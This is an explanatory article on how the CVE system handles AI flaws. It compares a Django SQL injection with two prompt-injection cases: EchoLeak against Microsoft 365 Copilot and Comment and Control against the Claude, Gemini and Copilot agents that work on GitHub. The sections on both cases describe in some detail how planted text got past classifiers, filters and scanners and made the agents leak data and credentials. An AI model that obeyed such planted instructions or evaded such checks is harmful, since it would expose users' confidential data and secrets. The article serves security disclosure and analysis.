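# Why AI vulnerabilities fit poorly into the CVE system: prompt injection, model extraction and compromised tool connections

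## How software flaws are reported and numbered

Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) is an international catalogue of publicly known security flaws in software and hardware. Each flaw has a number, such as CVE-2026-1207, which suppliers, security teams and scanning tools all use, so an administrator can tell when a supplier's notice and a scanner's warning concern the same flaw. The CVE Program, a voluntary effort, runs the catalogue. Under its rulebook, the *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), organisations called CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) assign the numbers. Many CNAs are companies that number the flaws in their own products. Others are open-source projects, national response teams, research groups or firms that run bug bounties.

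Products built on large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, have different kinds of flaws. An attacker can hide an instruction in an email that an assistant later obeys as if its user had written it, or copy much of a model by asking it enough questions. Only some of these flaws have CVE numbers, mostly because of details in the procedure for assigning them. Those details are easiest to see in a case where the procedure worked.

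### One flaw, from report to update

Django is a framework for building websites in Python. Sites built with it can store raster data (grids of values, such as satellite images) in PostGIS, a geographic extension of the PostgreSQL database, and search that data by band, meaning one layer of the grid. On 19 December 2025, Tarek Nakkouch reported a flaw in this search to Django's security team. If a site let visitors supply the band number, a visitor could supply database code instead, and the database would run it. This kind of flaw is called SQL injection, after the language programs use to query databases, because input that should be treated as data becomes part of the command.

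Django asks finders to send such reports by private email and to include a runnable proof of concept, meaning a minimal project with instructions for reproducing the failure. The team aims to acknowledge a report within three working days and resolve it within 90 days. According to the Django Software Foundation, when the team confirms a flaw, it sends the reporter the intended patch and asks whether it works. It also passes on the CVE number and asks the reporter not to disclose the flaw until the release, an arrangement known as an embargo.

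The foundation has been a CNA since October 2025, so it could number this flaw itself. The CVE Program's record, *Potential SQL injection via raster lookups on PostGIS* (2026), lists the dates. The foundation reserved CVE-2026-1207 on 19 January 2026, a week before it marked the flaw as confirmed, and released the fix on 3 February, 46 days after the report. About a week before any security release, Django announces the release date and the severity of the flaws, and privately sends the full description and patches to Linux distributors and others who distribute Django. SUSE (2026), a Linux distributor, created its page for the flaw on 28 January, presumably after such a notice.

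On the day itself, the developers put the patches into the public code and released versions 6.0.2, 5.2.11 and 4.2.28. Django also published an advisory that described the flaw and thanked Nakkouch. The CVE record appeared the same afternoon. Within two hours, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had added a severity score of 5.4 out of 10, or "medium", under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). Django had rated the flaw "high", as its policy requires for every SQL injection.

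A website remains vulnerable until someone installs the new version. People who run Django directly can check their version number, since 5.2.10 contains the flaw and 5.2.11 does not. But many people get Django through a Linux distribution that has its own package versions, so distributors have to identify which of their packages are affected. Distributors and vulnerability databases publish this information under the same CVE number, which lets readers match their pages. Debian's *CVE-2026-1207* lists two advisories and the status of each package. SUSE's page, last changed in September 2026, still showed one end-of-life module as affected. For scanners, INCIBE's *CVE-2026-1207* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, gives the version ranges in a standard machine-readable form, and OSV's *CVE-2026-1207*, from an open database of flaws, links to Red Hat's advisory and the affected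 code.

### Who does what

The Django case needed little more than a finder and a supplier. *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017, since revised as a website) describes more roles. It comes from the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which has handled reports of software flaws since 1988. In the guide, a finder discovers the flaw and usually also reports it, the supplier checks the report and makes a fix, and deployers, who run the product, install the fix. Coordinated disclosure is the process of sharing information about the flaw among these parties and then publishing it.

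Suppliers and researchers may keep a flaw under embargo because a public warning without a remedy can help attackers while users have nothing to install. A long embargo is risky, however, because other people can find the same flaw. Disputes therefore tend to be about when to publish and how much detail to include. Governments now push suppliers to settle these matters in advance. CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), written with the US National Security Agency and with Japanese, Dutch and British agencies, asks each supplier to publish a disclosure policy and to define how it will assess, fix and number reported flaws.

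When the supplier does not answer, or several suppliers have the same flaw, a coordinator can step in. The best-known coordinator, CERT/CC, also offers help when finder and supplier disagree, for instance on whether the behaviour is reproducible or affects security. It warns that it may decline a valid report because the severity is low or its staff lack the time. Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, CERT/CC publishes 45 days after the first report whether or not a patch exists, though it will negotiate and makes exceptions. Django's fix would have missed that date by a day. CISA also coordinates cases. A CERT/CC notice gave 17 September 2026 as the launch date of CISA's new reporting portal, VINCE-NT, through which all reports to CISA must go after 17 November.

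The CNA whose scope best fits the product, often the supplier, gets the first chance to assign the number. If it does not, a CNA of last resort, which has a broader scope, can assign one. MITRE, an American non-profit, is a CNA of last resort and also the CVE Program's secretariat. In the sequence CERT/CC describes, the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) copies the record once it is public and adds information such as a severity score, but the NVD's practice has since changed.

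The CVE Program does not require a particular disclosure policy, so a finder who publishes a flaw without first reporting it privately can still get a number for it. A CNA must not number a flaw that it intends to keep private, unless someone else has published it or is likely to. Under the rules, flaws should be published if they could do significant harm, or if people other than the supplier need to act or assess their risk. A supplier that quietly fixes a modest flaw in a service on its own computers is under little pressure to create a record, and most people use language models through such services.

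### What counts as a vulnerability

The CVE Program's definition of a vulnerability has two parts, joined by a semicolon without an "and" or "or". The first is an "instance of one or more weaknesses in a Product that can be exploited", causing damage to confidentiality, integrity or availability. The second is a set of conditions or behaviours that lets someone violate "an explicit or implicit security policy". The parts read most naturally as alternatives, and CERT/CC uses the second alone as its own definition.

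A weakness is a type of mistake, such as SQL injection, which the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) lists as CWE-89. The vulnerability CVE-2026-1207 is one occurrence of that mistake in one product. An exploit is software that uses a vulnerability, here perhaps a script that sends the crafted band number. An incident is an actual or attempted violation of a security policy, such as a thief reading a shop's customer table through the flaw. A break-in with a stolen password is also an incident, even though the product may have no vulnerability.

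CERT/CC also separates a product, such as Django, from an instance of it, such as a shop's website running Django. If a flaw affects only raster data, a site that uses none may be safe on the flawed version. Another site may be open to attack on a sound version because its owner has set it up badly. CVE numbers identify flaws in products, not instances. This matters for AI assistants because customers often assemble them from a model, their own instructions and a choice of tools, and a dangerous combination may exist in only one customer's set-up.

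What counts as an "implicit" policy is open to argument, as two Django cases show. Django's team rejects reports that a site can pass a visitor's text into `extra()`, a function for writing raw SQL. Such functions give the developer full control over the query, and Django's documentation makes the developer responsible for what goes in. The raster search, by contrast, is an ordinary feature, so a developer could reasonably expect Django to handle the value safely, although the advisory reminded everyone to validate untrusted input. In both cases a visitor's text reaches the database as a command, but whether that is a vulnerability in Django depends on what Django had taken responsibility for preventing. That question is much harder to settle for language models, which are built to follow instructions written in ordinary text.

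Once a CNA has reasonable evidence of a vulnerability, it should assign a number if the flaw is public or soon will be and the product falls within its scope. It should give separate numbers to flaws that are independently fixable, meaning that a developer can repair one without repairing the other. For example, Django's releases of 3 February fixed three SQL injections in different features, and each has its own number. A CNA that cannot tell whether two problems are separate should use one number. If it cannot decide, after an honest effort, whether something is a vulnerability, it should lean towards assigning a number so that people have a name for the issue.

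### What a record contains

The rules require little of a record, and Django's meets the requirements easily.

| Required content | In the record of CVE-2026-1207 |
|---|---|
| At least one affected product | Django, in three release series: 4.2 up to 4.2.27, 5.2 up to 5.2.10, and 6.0 up to 6.0.1 |
| A type or cause | CWE-89, SQL injection |
| A description in prose | Remote attackers can inject SQL through the band index of a raster search |
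| At least one public reference | Three links, among them Django's advisory |

A CNA may enter a product's status as "unknown" while it investigates, and since August 2026 it may leave out the type for a time if it cannot yet determine one. The record should also name the fixed versions. The public reference has to exist by the time the record appears and has to be something other than the record itself, so a flaw cannot enter the catalogue on the CNA's bare word. A severity score is not on the list of required content. (The description in Django's record also thanks Nakkouch, which the current rules forbid in that field, since credits have a place of their own. CNAs are not always strict about these things.)

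### Where the procedure works best

This case was easy largely because of the kind of product Django is. It is a bounded body of code with version numbers, and anyone can download and inspect it. The failure was reproducible, since a crafted value that gets through on one copy of version 5.2.10 should get through on another copy with the same set-up. One team had the authority and skill to fix it, and the fix was a discrete code change that Nakkouch could test before release. Afterwards, people could check their version number to see whether they still had the flawed code.

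The reporting procedure stalls early when no supplier is responsible for a flaw. CERT/CC ran into this with VU#425163, a vulnerability note about classifiers, which are programs that sort inputs such as images into categories. An attacker can slightly alter an input to fool any classifier trained by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a model step by step to reduce its errors. CERT/CC considered whom to notify. The researchers who published the paper on gradient descent had not deployed any systems, and they could not fix the flaw by publishing another paper. Developers of systems that use such classifiers could act, but no list of them existed, and outsiders often could not tell whether a product contained a classifier. CERT/CC concluded that its usual model, in which the supplier is best placed to fix a flaw, may not suit some problems in AI.

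Customers of hosted services have nothing to install and usually no version to look up, because the operator changes the software for everyone at once. This makes repair faster and a public record less useful to customers, and CERT/CC observes that public disclosure is less common for flaws in hosted services. The CVE Program accepts such flaws and requires the tag "exclusively-hosted-service" on records in which every known affected product exists only as a hosted service.

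CNAs should assign numbers to vulnerabilities "whether or not a Fix is available". Rule 4.2.3 also forbids a CNA to base its decision solely on the type of technology, and lists artificial intelligence and machine learning among its examples. This rule has been in place since at least August 2024, when the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024) took effect. A CNA can still refuse on other grounds, for example that the behaviour has no security impact, or that the attack merely gets past a detector that was inherently imperfect. So when an AI flaw has no number, there must be a more specific reason than a ban on AI flaws.

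### Language models, agents and MCP

A language model is a program that continues text. It calculates how likely each possible next word or piece of a word is, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The calculation depends on the model's parameters, a very large set of numbers whose values come from training on large amounts of text. Most products pick with some randomness, so the same question can produce different answers, and an attack that works once may fail the next time.

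The context window is the text that the model reads when it produces an answer. It usually holds the developer's instructions, the user's message, any documents the application has fetched and the output of any tools. Special markers show where each part begins, and developers train models to give some parts more authority than others, but the model reads everything as a single sequence. Ordinary language models cannot enforce a separation between instructions and data the way databases can. A program can send a database the query and the visitor's value separately, and the database will then never treat the value as code.

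An agent is a language model connected to tools that let it act, for example by running commands or sending messages. The model itself only writes text. When that text contains a tool request in the agreed format, the surrounding program carries out the request, adds the result to the context window and lets the model continue. This often repeats for many rounds without a person watching.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting AI applications to tools, so tool developers don't have to write a new connection for every application. The application is called the host, and the program that offers the tools is called the server. The host runs a separate client to manage its connection to each server. According to *Atlas survey* (2026), a technical summary of the protocol, the host can start a server as a process on the user's machine or reach it over the web.

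The client first sends a `tools/list` request. The server replies with the name, plain-language description and arguments of each tool, and the host normally places these in the context window for the model to read. If the model then writes a call to a tool, the client sends the server a `tools/call` request. Composio's *The MCP 2026-07-28 Update* gives the example of a call to a tool named "search" with the query "otters". The server carries out the call and returns a result, which also goes into the context window. So an outside party's text can reach the model twice, first in the descriptions and then in the results.

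The current Model Context Protocol specification dates from 28 July 2026. It drops the opening handshake and session of earlier versions, and every request now carries its own version and capabilities. If a server needs a confirmation or a missing detail mid-call, it can answer "input_required", and the client repeats the call with the user's reply (Model Context Protocol blog, 2026). Servers can change their tools after a user has approved them, and replies to `tools/list` now include how long they stay fresh (another Model Context Protocol blog post, 2026). Listing and calling tools work much as before, so what follows about older versions mostly still applies.

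The Model Context Protocol (MCP) covers only the exchange of information. Its documentation leaves each application to determine how it uses the model and manages the text it receives, so hosts can differ in whether they show users a tool's full description. When something goes wrong, the maker of the host, the developer of the model, the author of the server and the maintainers of the protocol can each blame one of the others.

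### Four kinds of attack

Prompt injection, named after SQL injection, occurs when a model follows text from an untrusted source as an instruction. The injection is indirect when the text is in material the model was asked to read, such as a web page or an incoming email. The victim is then the person who asked for a summary of the page. With an agent, the planted instruction may also trigger a tool, which can do much more damage than a bad summary.

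In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and words a request so that the model produces something its developer has forbidden, such as instructions for making a weapon. The developer's policy has clearly failed, but it may not count as a *security* policy. The attacker may have gained no access to anyone's data or computers, and the CVE Program tells CNAs not to count behaviour without a security impact as a vulnerability.

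Model extraction means recovering a model's parameters, or reproducing its behaviour in another model, by querying it and studying the answers. The owner loses the confidentiality of an expensive model. Yet each query on its own may be an ordinary use of the service, and it can be hard to identify the line of code at fault.

A supply-chain compromise reaches the victim through something the victim's software depends on, such as a library, an update or a developer's stolen account. MCP servers are attractive targets because a local server can run with its user's own permissions and also feeds text to the model. CNAs may treat a product that has been modified to be malicious as a vulnerability, but they must not do so with general-purpose code that was deliberately malicious from the start. Two packages that steal the same emails can therefore be classified differently.

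## EchoLeak: a prompt injection with a CVE record

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant in Outlook, Word, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs. In January 2025 the company Aim Security told Microsoft that a stranger could steal a company's data by emailing one of its employees, who would not have to click on anything. Aim named the attack EchoLeak. Microsoft fixed the flaw and published a record for it, CVE-2025-32711, on 11 June 2025. EchoLeak shows that a prompt injection can get a CVE number, but its record is much less informative than Django's, partly because Copilot is a hosted service and partly because of the nature of the flaw.

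### From the email to the attacker's server

When an employee asks Copilot a question, a search system finds related passages in the employee's mailbox, files and chats and copies them into the context window. Outsiders can't question Copilot themselves, but they can add text to the mailbox by sending an email. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) gives Aim's own account of how the attack used this.

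The search first has to find the email, and the attacker doesn't know what the employee will ask. Aim therefore wrote a long email that repeated the instructions under headings on common office subjects, such as onboarding and leave. If the search system splits long messages into pieces, each piece is another chance to match a question. Aim reports that this worked for various topics but doesn't give a success rate.

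Microsoft also had a classifier meant to stop prompt injections before they reached the model. Aim got past it by addressing the instructions to the human recipient and never mentioning Copilot or AI. The model then read the email alongside the employee's confidential material and followed the instructions. It picked out the most sensitive information in the context window and wrote it into a web address on the attacker's server. Anyone who runs a server can see the addresses requested from it, so one request for that address would deliver the data to the attacker.

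Copilot removes links to outside sites from its answers, but it only recognised links in the usual notation, with the address right after the link's text. It left in links written in another notation, which puts the address on a separate line. A user still has to click a link, so Aim instead made the model insert an image, which browsers fetch automatically.

The last obstacle was the content security policy on Copilot's web page, which lists the domains from which a browser may load material. The attacker's server wasn't on the list, but Microsoft Teams was, and a Teams service would fetch any address that a browser passed to it. The browser therefore requested the image from Teams, which requested it from the attacker's server. The attacker had also written in the email that its "recipient" should never refer to it, so Copilot didn't cite it as a source.

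Aim calls this a "zero-click" attack. The employee doesn't have to click anything, but still has to ask Copilot something that leads it to retrieve the email.

### Ordinary errors and the model's error

| What happened | What failed | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|
| The email reached the model | The classifier took it for a message to a person | Missed detection |
| The model followed the email | The model treated a stranger's text as an instruction | The model's |
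| The address stayed in the answer | The link filter missed one notation | Ordinary software error |
| The browser's request got out | A permitted Teams service fetched any address | Ordinary software error |

Developers can fix the two ordinary errors by making the filter recognise the other notation and restricting what the Teams service fetches, then write a test for each change. Either fix would have broken the chain as Aim built it, although an attacker might have found another way to get data out. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, list defences against each step. They expect a strict content security policy to stop the automatic leak, but don't expect the same of marking outside text as untrusted in the context window. They relied on public material and ran no experiments.

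Willison (2025) describes the wider pattern as a combination of private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send data out. An attacker needs all three, so a supplier can stop a particular attack by removing any one. Microsoft could therefore close the route EchoLeak used while leaving the model about as likely as before to follow instructions in an email. That error has no comparable fix, and tests of published defences give some idea of whether anyone can remove it.

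It is unclear whether the whole chain should have one CVE number. Aim counts three distinct vulnerabilities in its main chain. Independently fixable flaws should get separate numbers, but the CVE Program tells CNAs to treat interdependent conditions that cause a vulnerability as one. The gap in the link filter was harmful even without Teams, since an employee could have clicked the link, and the Teams service could be repaired without changing the filter. That seems a fairly good case for giving these two flaws separate numbers. A number for the classifier's miss would be harder to justify, because the rules generally exclude ways to bypass inherently imperfect detectors.

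Microsoft assigned one CVE number to the whole attack chain and described the flaw as "AI command injection" that discloses information. That description covers the chain's result but doesn't identify any of its parts.

### Five months to a fix

Aim's researchers spent about three months reverse engineering Copilot, co-founder Adir Gruss told Fortune (Goldman, 2025, *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*). They reported the flaw in January. Microsoft reserved the CVE number on 9 April and attempted a fix that month, but found further problems in May. It finished the repair on its own servers before the end of May, and Aim held back its research until then. Fortune published the story on 11 June, about 80 minutes before the CVE record appeared.

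Gruss called five months very long for this kind of flaw. CERT/CC's default deadline of 45 days would have expired by mid-March, and Django took 46 days in total. Gruss attributed the delay to how new the flaw was, which meant it took time to find the right teams at Microsoft and explain the problem to them.

That can only be part of the reason. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier Copilot flaw that allowed prompt injection. A researcher reported it to Microsoft in February 2024, and Microsoft fixed it that July. There too, an email carried the instructions and Copilot searched the inbox for sensitive information, but the victim had to click a link to send it out. Microsoft had therefore already spent about five months on most of this pattern. Willison likewise considered EchoLeak an extended variant of attacks on a dozen other products. Aim mainly removed the need for a click.

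Microsoft has disclosed little about the repair. It told Fortune that it had updated its products, that no customers were affected and that it was adding more defences. Reddy and Gujral give a second-hand account of two changes. Copilot now strips the overlooked kind of link, along with embedded images, from outside content, and customers reportedly have options to keep outside messages out of some answers. The person who found the Django flaw could run the proposed patch on his own computer, but outsiders can test Microsoft's repair only by sending Copilot more emails and seeing what happens.

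### A record with nothing to install

Microsoft's record for EchoLeak has the "exclusively-hosted-service" tag. *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), the copy of that record in GCVE's public database, has only a hyphen where Django's record has version ranges.

Databases and forecasting tools handle this badly. The record's machine-readable product pattern covers every version of Copilot with no end point, so software relying on it alone would treat Copilot as vulnerable indefinitely. OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) shows "No vendor fix or workaround currently provided", although Microsoft had fixed the flaw before it published the record. EPSS, an automated forecast, estimates the chance that someone will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. Its estimate for EchoLeak rose from about 0.1 percent in July 2025 to about 7 percent in GCVE's later copy, long after Microsoft says it fixed the flaw.

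EchoLeak easily meets rule 4.2.2.2's first ground for publication, significant harm, because it exposed anything in Copilot's context window, including chat history and files, to a stranger with an email account.

Customers didn't need to take any action, and heise online's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot shows risk of AI agents* reports that the publication was only for transparency. But customers may still have had a risk to assess, which is the rule's other ground. A hospital or a bank might want to know whether data leaked before May 2025, particularly if it is legally required to report such losses. According to Ravia, no administrator's setting could have prevented the attack, so customers couldn't confirm they were unaffected by checking their configuration. They had to rely on Microsoft's assurance that nobody was affected.

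The rules let a CNA identify an affected product by dates as well as by versions. For a hosted service, customers could use the dates when the flaw was open to work out which logs to check, but Microsoft's record doesn't include them.

The record also does little to distinguish EchoLeak from other flaws, though under the rules it should. STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-26133* (2026) shows a later Copilot flaw whose record has the same title as EchoLeak's and, apart from a capital letter, the same one-sentence description. EchoLeak's record had no link to Aim's research until August 2025, almost two months after publication.

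Even a CVE record with little detail gives the flaw a shared name and other suppliers a reason to check their own assistants. Microsoft has kept publishing these records. VPN Central's *Microsoft Fixes Critical Copilot Flaws That Could Expose Sensitive Data* reports three more on 7 May 2026, all for flaws Microsoft had already fixed in the cloud. But some agents with similar problems never got a record.

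### How the score comes to 9.3

Microsoft scored EchoLeak 9.3 out of 10 ("critical") under CVSS 3.1. It chose the following values for the eight base metrics, shown with their standard weights.

| Metric | Microsoft's choice | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | Network | 0.85 |
| Attack complexity | Low | 0.77 |
| Privileges required | None | 0.85 |
| User interaction | None | 0.85 |
| Scope | Changed | Selects the formula |
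| Confidentiality | High | 0.56 |
| Integrity | Low | 0.22 |
| Availability | None | 0 |

"Scope" is whether the damage reaches beyond the vulnerable component into something under a different security authority. NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Equations* give one formula for a changed scope and another for an unchanged one. With Microsoft's choices, the calculation has four steps:

1. Exploitability is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.887.
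2. The three kinds of damage combine to 1 − (1 − 0.56) × (1 − 0.22) × (1 − 0) = 0.6568.
3. For a changed scope, impact is 7.52 × (0.6568 − 0.029) − 3.25 × (0.6568 − 0.02)¹⁵ = 4.717.
4. The base score is 1.08 × (3.887 + 4.717) = 9.29, which CVSS rounds up to 9.3.

The NVD gave the same flaw 7.5, or "high". It rated the scope as unchanged and saw no damage to integrity, meaning that the attacker altered nothing. Impact is then 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.595, and adding the same exploitability gives 7.48, which rounds up to 7.5. The disagreement over scope affects the score more than the one over integrity, since changing only the scope in the NVD's version raises the score to 8.6, while changing only integrity raises it to 8.2.

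Neither choice is clearly wrong. Copilot sits between the employee and data that Microsoft stores in other services, and people can reasonably disagree about where one component ends. Opinions differ even more on integrity. Ravia claims a "complete compromise" of Copilot's data integrity, which would raise Microsoft's score to 10.0. That claim seems hard to defend for an attack whose purpose was to read data. CISA, which adds its own assessment to CVE records, first rated the technical impact "partial" and changed it to "total" three days later.

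The user interaction rating is also debatable. Microsoft chose "none", but the attack runs only after the employee asks Copilot a suitable question. If that counts as interaction, the metric's weight drops from 0.85 to 0.62 and Microsoft's score of 9.3 becomes 8.2. For the later flaw with the same description, Microsoft chose "required" and an unchanged scope, and STAR Labs lists the resulting score as 7.1. The records don't include a reason for the different ratings.

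### No metric for the success rate

An attack that makes an assistant leak data with one malicious email in fifty can get the same CVSS score as an attack that works every time, if the two are otherwise alike.

Attack complexity is the nearest metric. "Low" means an attacker can expect repeatable success, and "high" means success depends on conditions outside the attacker's control. With only two settings, the metric can't distinguish a success rate of 2 percent from one of 60 percent. Yet a "high" rating would have cut EchoLeak's score from 9.3 to 7.5. INCIBE's *Measuring the severity of vulnerabilities* adds that assessors should assume the attacker knows the target's default defences well. This supports Microsoft's "low" rating, because such an attacker would already know about the classifier.

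The impact metrics don't include the attack's success rate either because, as INCIBE explains, they cover only the consequences of a successful attack. CVSS also has optional temporal metrics, which cover the maturity of exploit code, whether a fix exists and confidence in the report. Microsoft marked the exploit code as "unproven", although Aim had a working proof of concept, and marked the fix as official. Those choices lower the score to 8.1 but don't reflect how often the attack works.

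This simplification is tolerable for a reproducible flaw such as Django's, but a language model's answers vary, and a supplier can replace the model behind a service overnight. FIRST, the non-profit that owns CVSS, states in its *CVSS v3.1 User Guide* that base metrics represent qualities that are "constant over time and across user environments". The success rate of a prompt injection may vary in both respects.

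OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, has proposed a scoring system for AI called AIVSS. An assessor starts with a score from CVSS 4.0, the newer version, and adds ten factors about the agent, such as whether it can change its own instructions. According to *OWASP AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS)*, a summary of the project, OWASP published version 0.8 for community review on 19 March 2026, and version 1.0 has not yet been ratified.

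The most relevant factor seems to be "non-determinism", which scores whether a flaw appears inconsistently, making it harder to detect. This is a poor substitute for a success rate because a flaw that appears only occasionally gets a higher score, even though an attack that usually fails would normally be less worrying.

The arithmetic also has problems. In one published form of AIVSS, the assessor scores each of ten factors 0, 0.5 or 1, adds them up, averages the total with the CVSS score and applies an optional multiplier for the threat. If, for illustration, the CVSS score is EchoLeak's 9.3 and the agent's factors add up to 6, the average is 7.65, so accounting for the agent's extra risks lowers the score. Version 0.8 describes its method as amplification, so OWASP may have dropped the average. It also includes a caveat about ordinal scales, on which 1 ranks above 0.5 but isn't necessarily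 twice as much, so adding ten such ranks gives a number that looks more precise than it is.

AIVSS may still help a company compare its agents. For a single prompt injection, publishing the number of attempts and successes, along with the model and the date, would be more useful. Aim didn't publish those figures for EchoLeak, so even a perfect metric would have had no data to use.

### Prompt injections with version numbers

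Some prompt injections fit the CVE format better because customers run the software themselves. GitLab, a platform for storing and reviewing code, has a record for a prompt injection that leaked private issues (entries in a project's list of bugs and tasks). Many organisations run GitLab on their own servers, and their administrators can check the version ranges in the record. GitLab also offers a hosted version, but CVE rules forbid the hosted-service tag when a flaw affects both hosted and self-run software, because some customers still have to install an update.

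Amazon's CVE record for Strands Agents Tools, a library of ready-made tools for building agents, covers versions before 0.8.5. Amazon can't fix the copies inside other people's applications, so each developer has to install the new version. The CVE number serves the same purpose here as it did for Django.

The record for DeepSeek-Reasonix, an open-source AI agent, is about as specific as Django's. It identifies the faulty function, source file, patch and repaired version, 2.53.0. However, its list of affected versions starts at 2.0, although the original submission was about version 1.17.8.

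A version number often identifies only the program around the model. If an application uses a model on someone else's server, that model can change while the application's version stays the same. An administrator running the repaired version knows that the developers closed one particular route for hostile text, but the model may still follow hostile text that arrives by another.

### A weakness type that half fits

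The Common Weakness Enumeration has had an entry for prompt injection, CWE-1427, since late 2024. CIRCL's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* reproduces the entry, which covers products that build prompts from outside data so that the model fails to distinguish a user's input from the developer's instructions. CIRCL's database listed 29 CVE records that use it, a small number given how many products now contain a language model. One is for OpsTree REMS, a monitoring product whose chat assistant would reveal its hidden instructions to any logged-in user who phrased the request in the right way.

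That is a direct injection, in which a user types the attack. The entry is less clear about indirect injection. Its description warns about untrusted material from outside sources such as Wikipedia, which suggests that EchoLeak belongs there. But the mapping guidance, which explains when to use the type, says a different type might be needed when a product builds prompts from third-party sources it should not have trusted, and gives indirect prompt injection as an example. The guidance also excludes some jailbreaks, but doesn't name a type to use instead.

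Microsoft first classified EchoLeak as CWE-77, command injection, which is the parent category of CWE-1427, rather than as CWE-1427 itself. In February 2026 it switched to CWE-74, an even broader category for special elements in output that another component then uses. CWE-74 describes the link and the image quite well, since Copilot's answer contained notation that the browser acted on, but it fits the email poorly because the email was ordinary English with no special elements to neutralise.

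The Reasonix record avoids the difficulty by listing both CWE-1427 and CWE-349 (accepting untrusted data along with trusted data), which the rules allow. CWE-349 would arguably have suited EchoLeak too, since Copilot put a stranger's email in the same context window as the company's confidential files.

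## Comment and Control: a prompt injection without a CVE record

On 15 April 2026 the security researcher Aonan Guan published an attack on three AI agents that work on GitHub, the website where many software projects keep their code. An outsider could write text on a project's page that made an agent reveal the project's credentials, the keys and tokens that give access to paid services and to the code. Guan first found the problem in an Anthropic product, then tested a Google product and a GitHub product with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University. All three companies paid for the reports. None of them assigned a CVE number or published an advisory, as Lyons (2026) reported the same day in *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds*.

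### From a title to a stolen key

On GitHub, people open a pull request to propose a change to a project, and file an issue to report a bug or request a feature. Both have a title and a description, and other people can comment on them. The GitHub Actions service can automatically run a job when someone opens a pull request, files an issue or comments on either. Many jobs need secrets, such as the key that identifies which account to bill for a language model's use. A job usually receives its secrets as environment variables, which are settings that a running program can read.

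Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review is a job of this kind, in which Claude checks pull requests for security flaws. Guan (2026) explains in *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* that it copied the pull request's title straight into the prompt, put no limits on Claude's tools and passed along all of the job's environment variables. Guan opened a pull request whose title told Claude to run certain commands and report the output. Claude did so, and the action posted the results, including an Anthropic key and a GitHub token, as a "security finding" in a public comment. The same output went into the job's log, which few people read. According to Lyons, an attacker could then change the title back to something harmless, close the pull request and delete the comment.

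Google's Gemini CLI Action, which responds to issues, put each issue's title, text and comments into the prompt. The researchers wrote a comment that imitated a section of trusted content. Gemini then disregarded its safety instructions and posted its own key in a public comment.

GitHub's Copilot Agent writes code for issues that a developer assigns to it. Here the researchers hid their instructions in an HTML comment, which GitHub doesn't display but the agent still reads, so the developer saw only an innocent request. GitHub had built three defences around the agent, in addition to those in the model and the prompt. The first removed secrets from the environment of any command the agent ran, but a command could still read them from the agent's main process and its MCP server. The second scanned the agent's changes for anything resembling a GitHub token, but missed tokens that the agent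 had encoded. The third was a firewall, but it had to let the agent send code to GitHub, so the stolen data left in an ordinary file in a pull request. The file contained four credentials from the MCP server's process.

Guan calls the attack Comment and Control, a play on "command and control", the term for the channel through which attackers direct machines they have hacked, which in this case is GitHub. Guan also distinguishes it from injections such as EchoLeak, which take effect only when a victim asks an assistant something. Opening a pull request or filing an issue can start the agent automatically, except with Copilot, where a developer has to assign the issue.

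A default GitHub setting limits the attack on Claude. Outsiders usually submit pull requests from a fork, their own copy of the project, and GitHub withholds secrets from jobs that such requests start. A stranger could therefore steal secrets this way only if the project's maintainers had given those jobs access. Guan says such projects exist but doesn't estimate how many. The default doesn't cover issues, which the attacks on Gemini and Copilot used.

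### Three payments and no advisory

The table shows what each company had done by mid-April 2026.

| | Claude Code Security Review | Gemini CLI Action | GitHub Copilot Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report date | October 2025 | Not given, but after the Claude finding | Not given, but after the Claude finding |
| Response | Rated critical, 9.4 out of 10 | Accepted | Closed as a known issue, later reopened |
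| Change made | Blocked one command and updated the documentation | Added protective instructions to the prompt | None announced |
| Bounty | $100 | $1,337 | $500 |
| Advisory | None | None | None |
| CVE number | None | None | None |

Anthropic first asked Guan whether the technique could also expose keys and tokens. After a demonstration, Anthropic raised the severity from 9.3 to 9.4 and paid the bounty in November 2025. The new score is slightly higher than the one Microsoft gave EchoLeak.

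GitHub at first said it couldn't reproduce the attack and that the issue posed no significant security risk. Guan then reverse engineered the part of the agent that filters environment variables and argued that GitHub had plainly meant to keep these secrets out of reach. GitHub reopened the report and paid in March 2026. It called the exposure a "previously identified architectural limitation" and said it was exploring further restrictions.

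Guan doubts that the changes solved much. In an update to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*, Guan pointed out that Google's new instructions leave Gemini with the same tools as before. Anthropic had blocked a single command instead of allowing only the tools a security review needs. Guan expected the method to still work on Claude with different wording, but hadn't attempted a full bypass after the fix.

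### Who can refuse a number

None of the companies answered Lyons's questions, so their reasons for not assigning CVE numbers are unknown. But the rules show how a flaw like this can go without one.

Rule 4.2.1 of the CVE Program gives the best-placed CNA the right of first refusal to assign a number. This right is strongest while a flaw is private. If the CNA decides that no vulnerability exists, the requester must use the program's dispute procedure. If the CNA agrees that there is a vulnerability but chooses not to number it, another CNA with a suitable scope, or a CNA of last resort, can do so.

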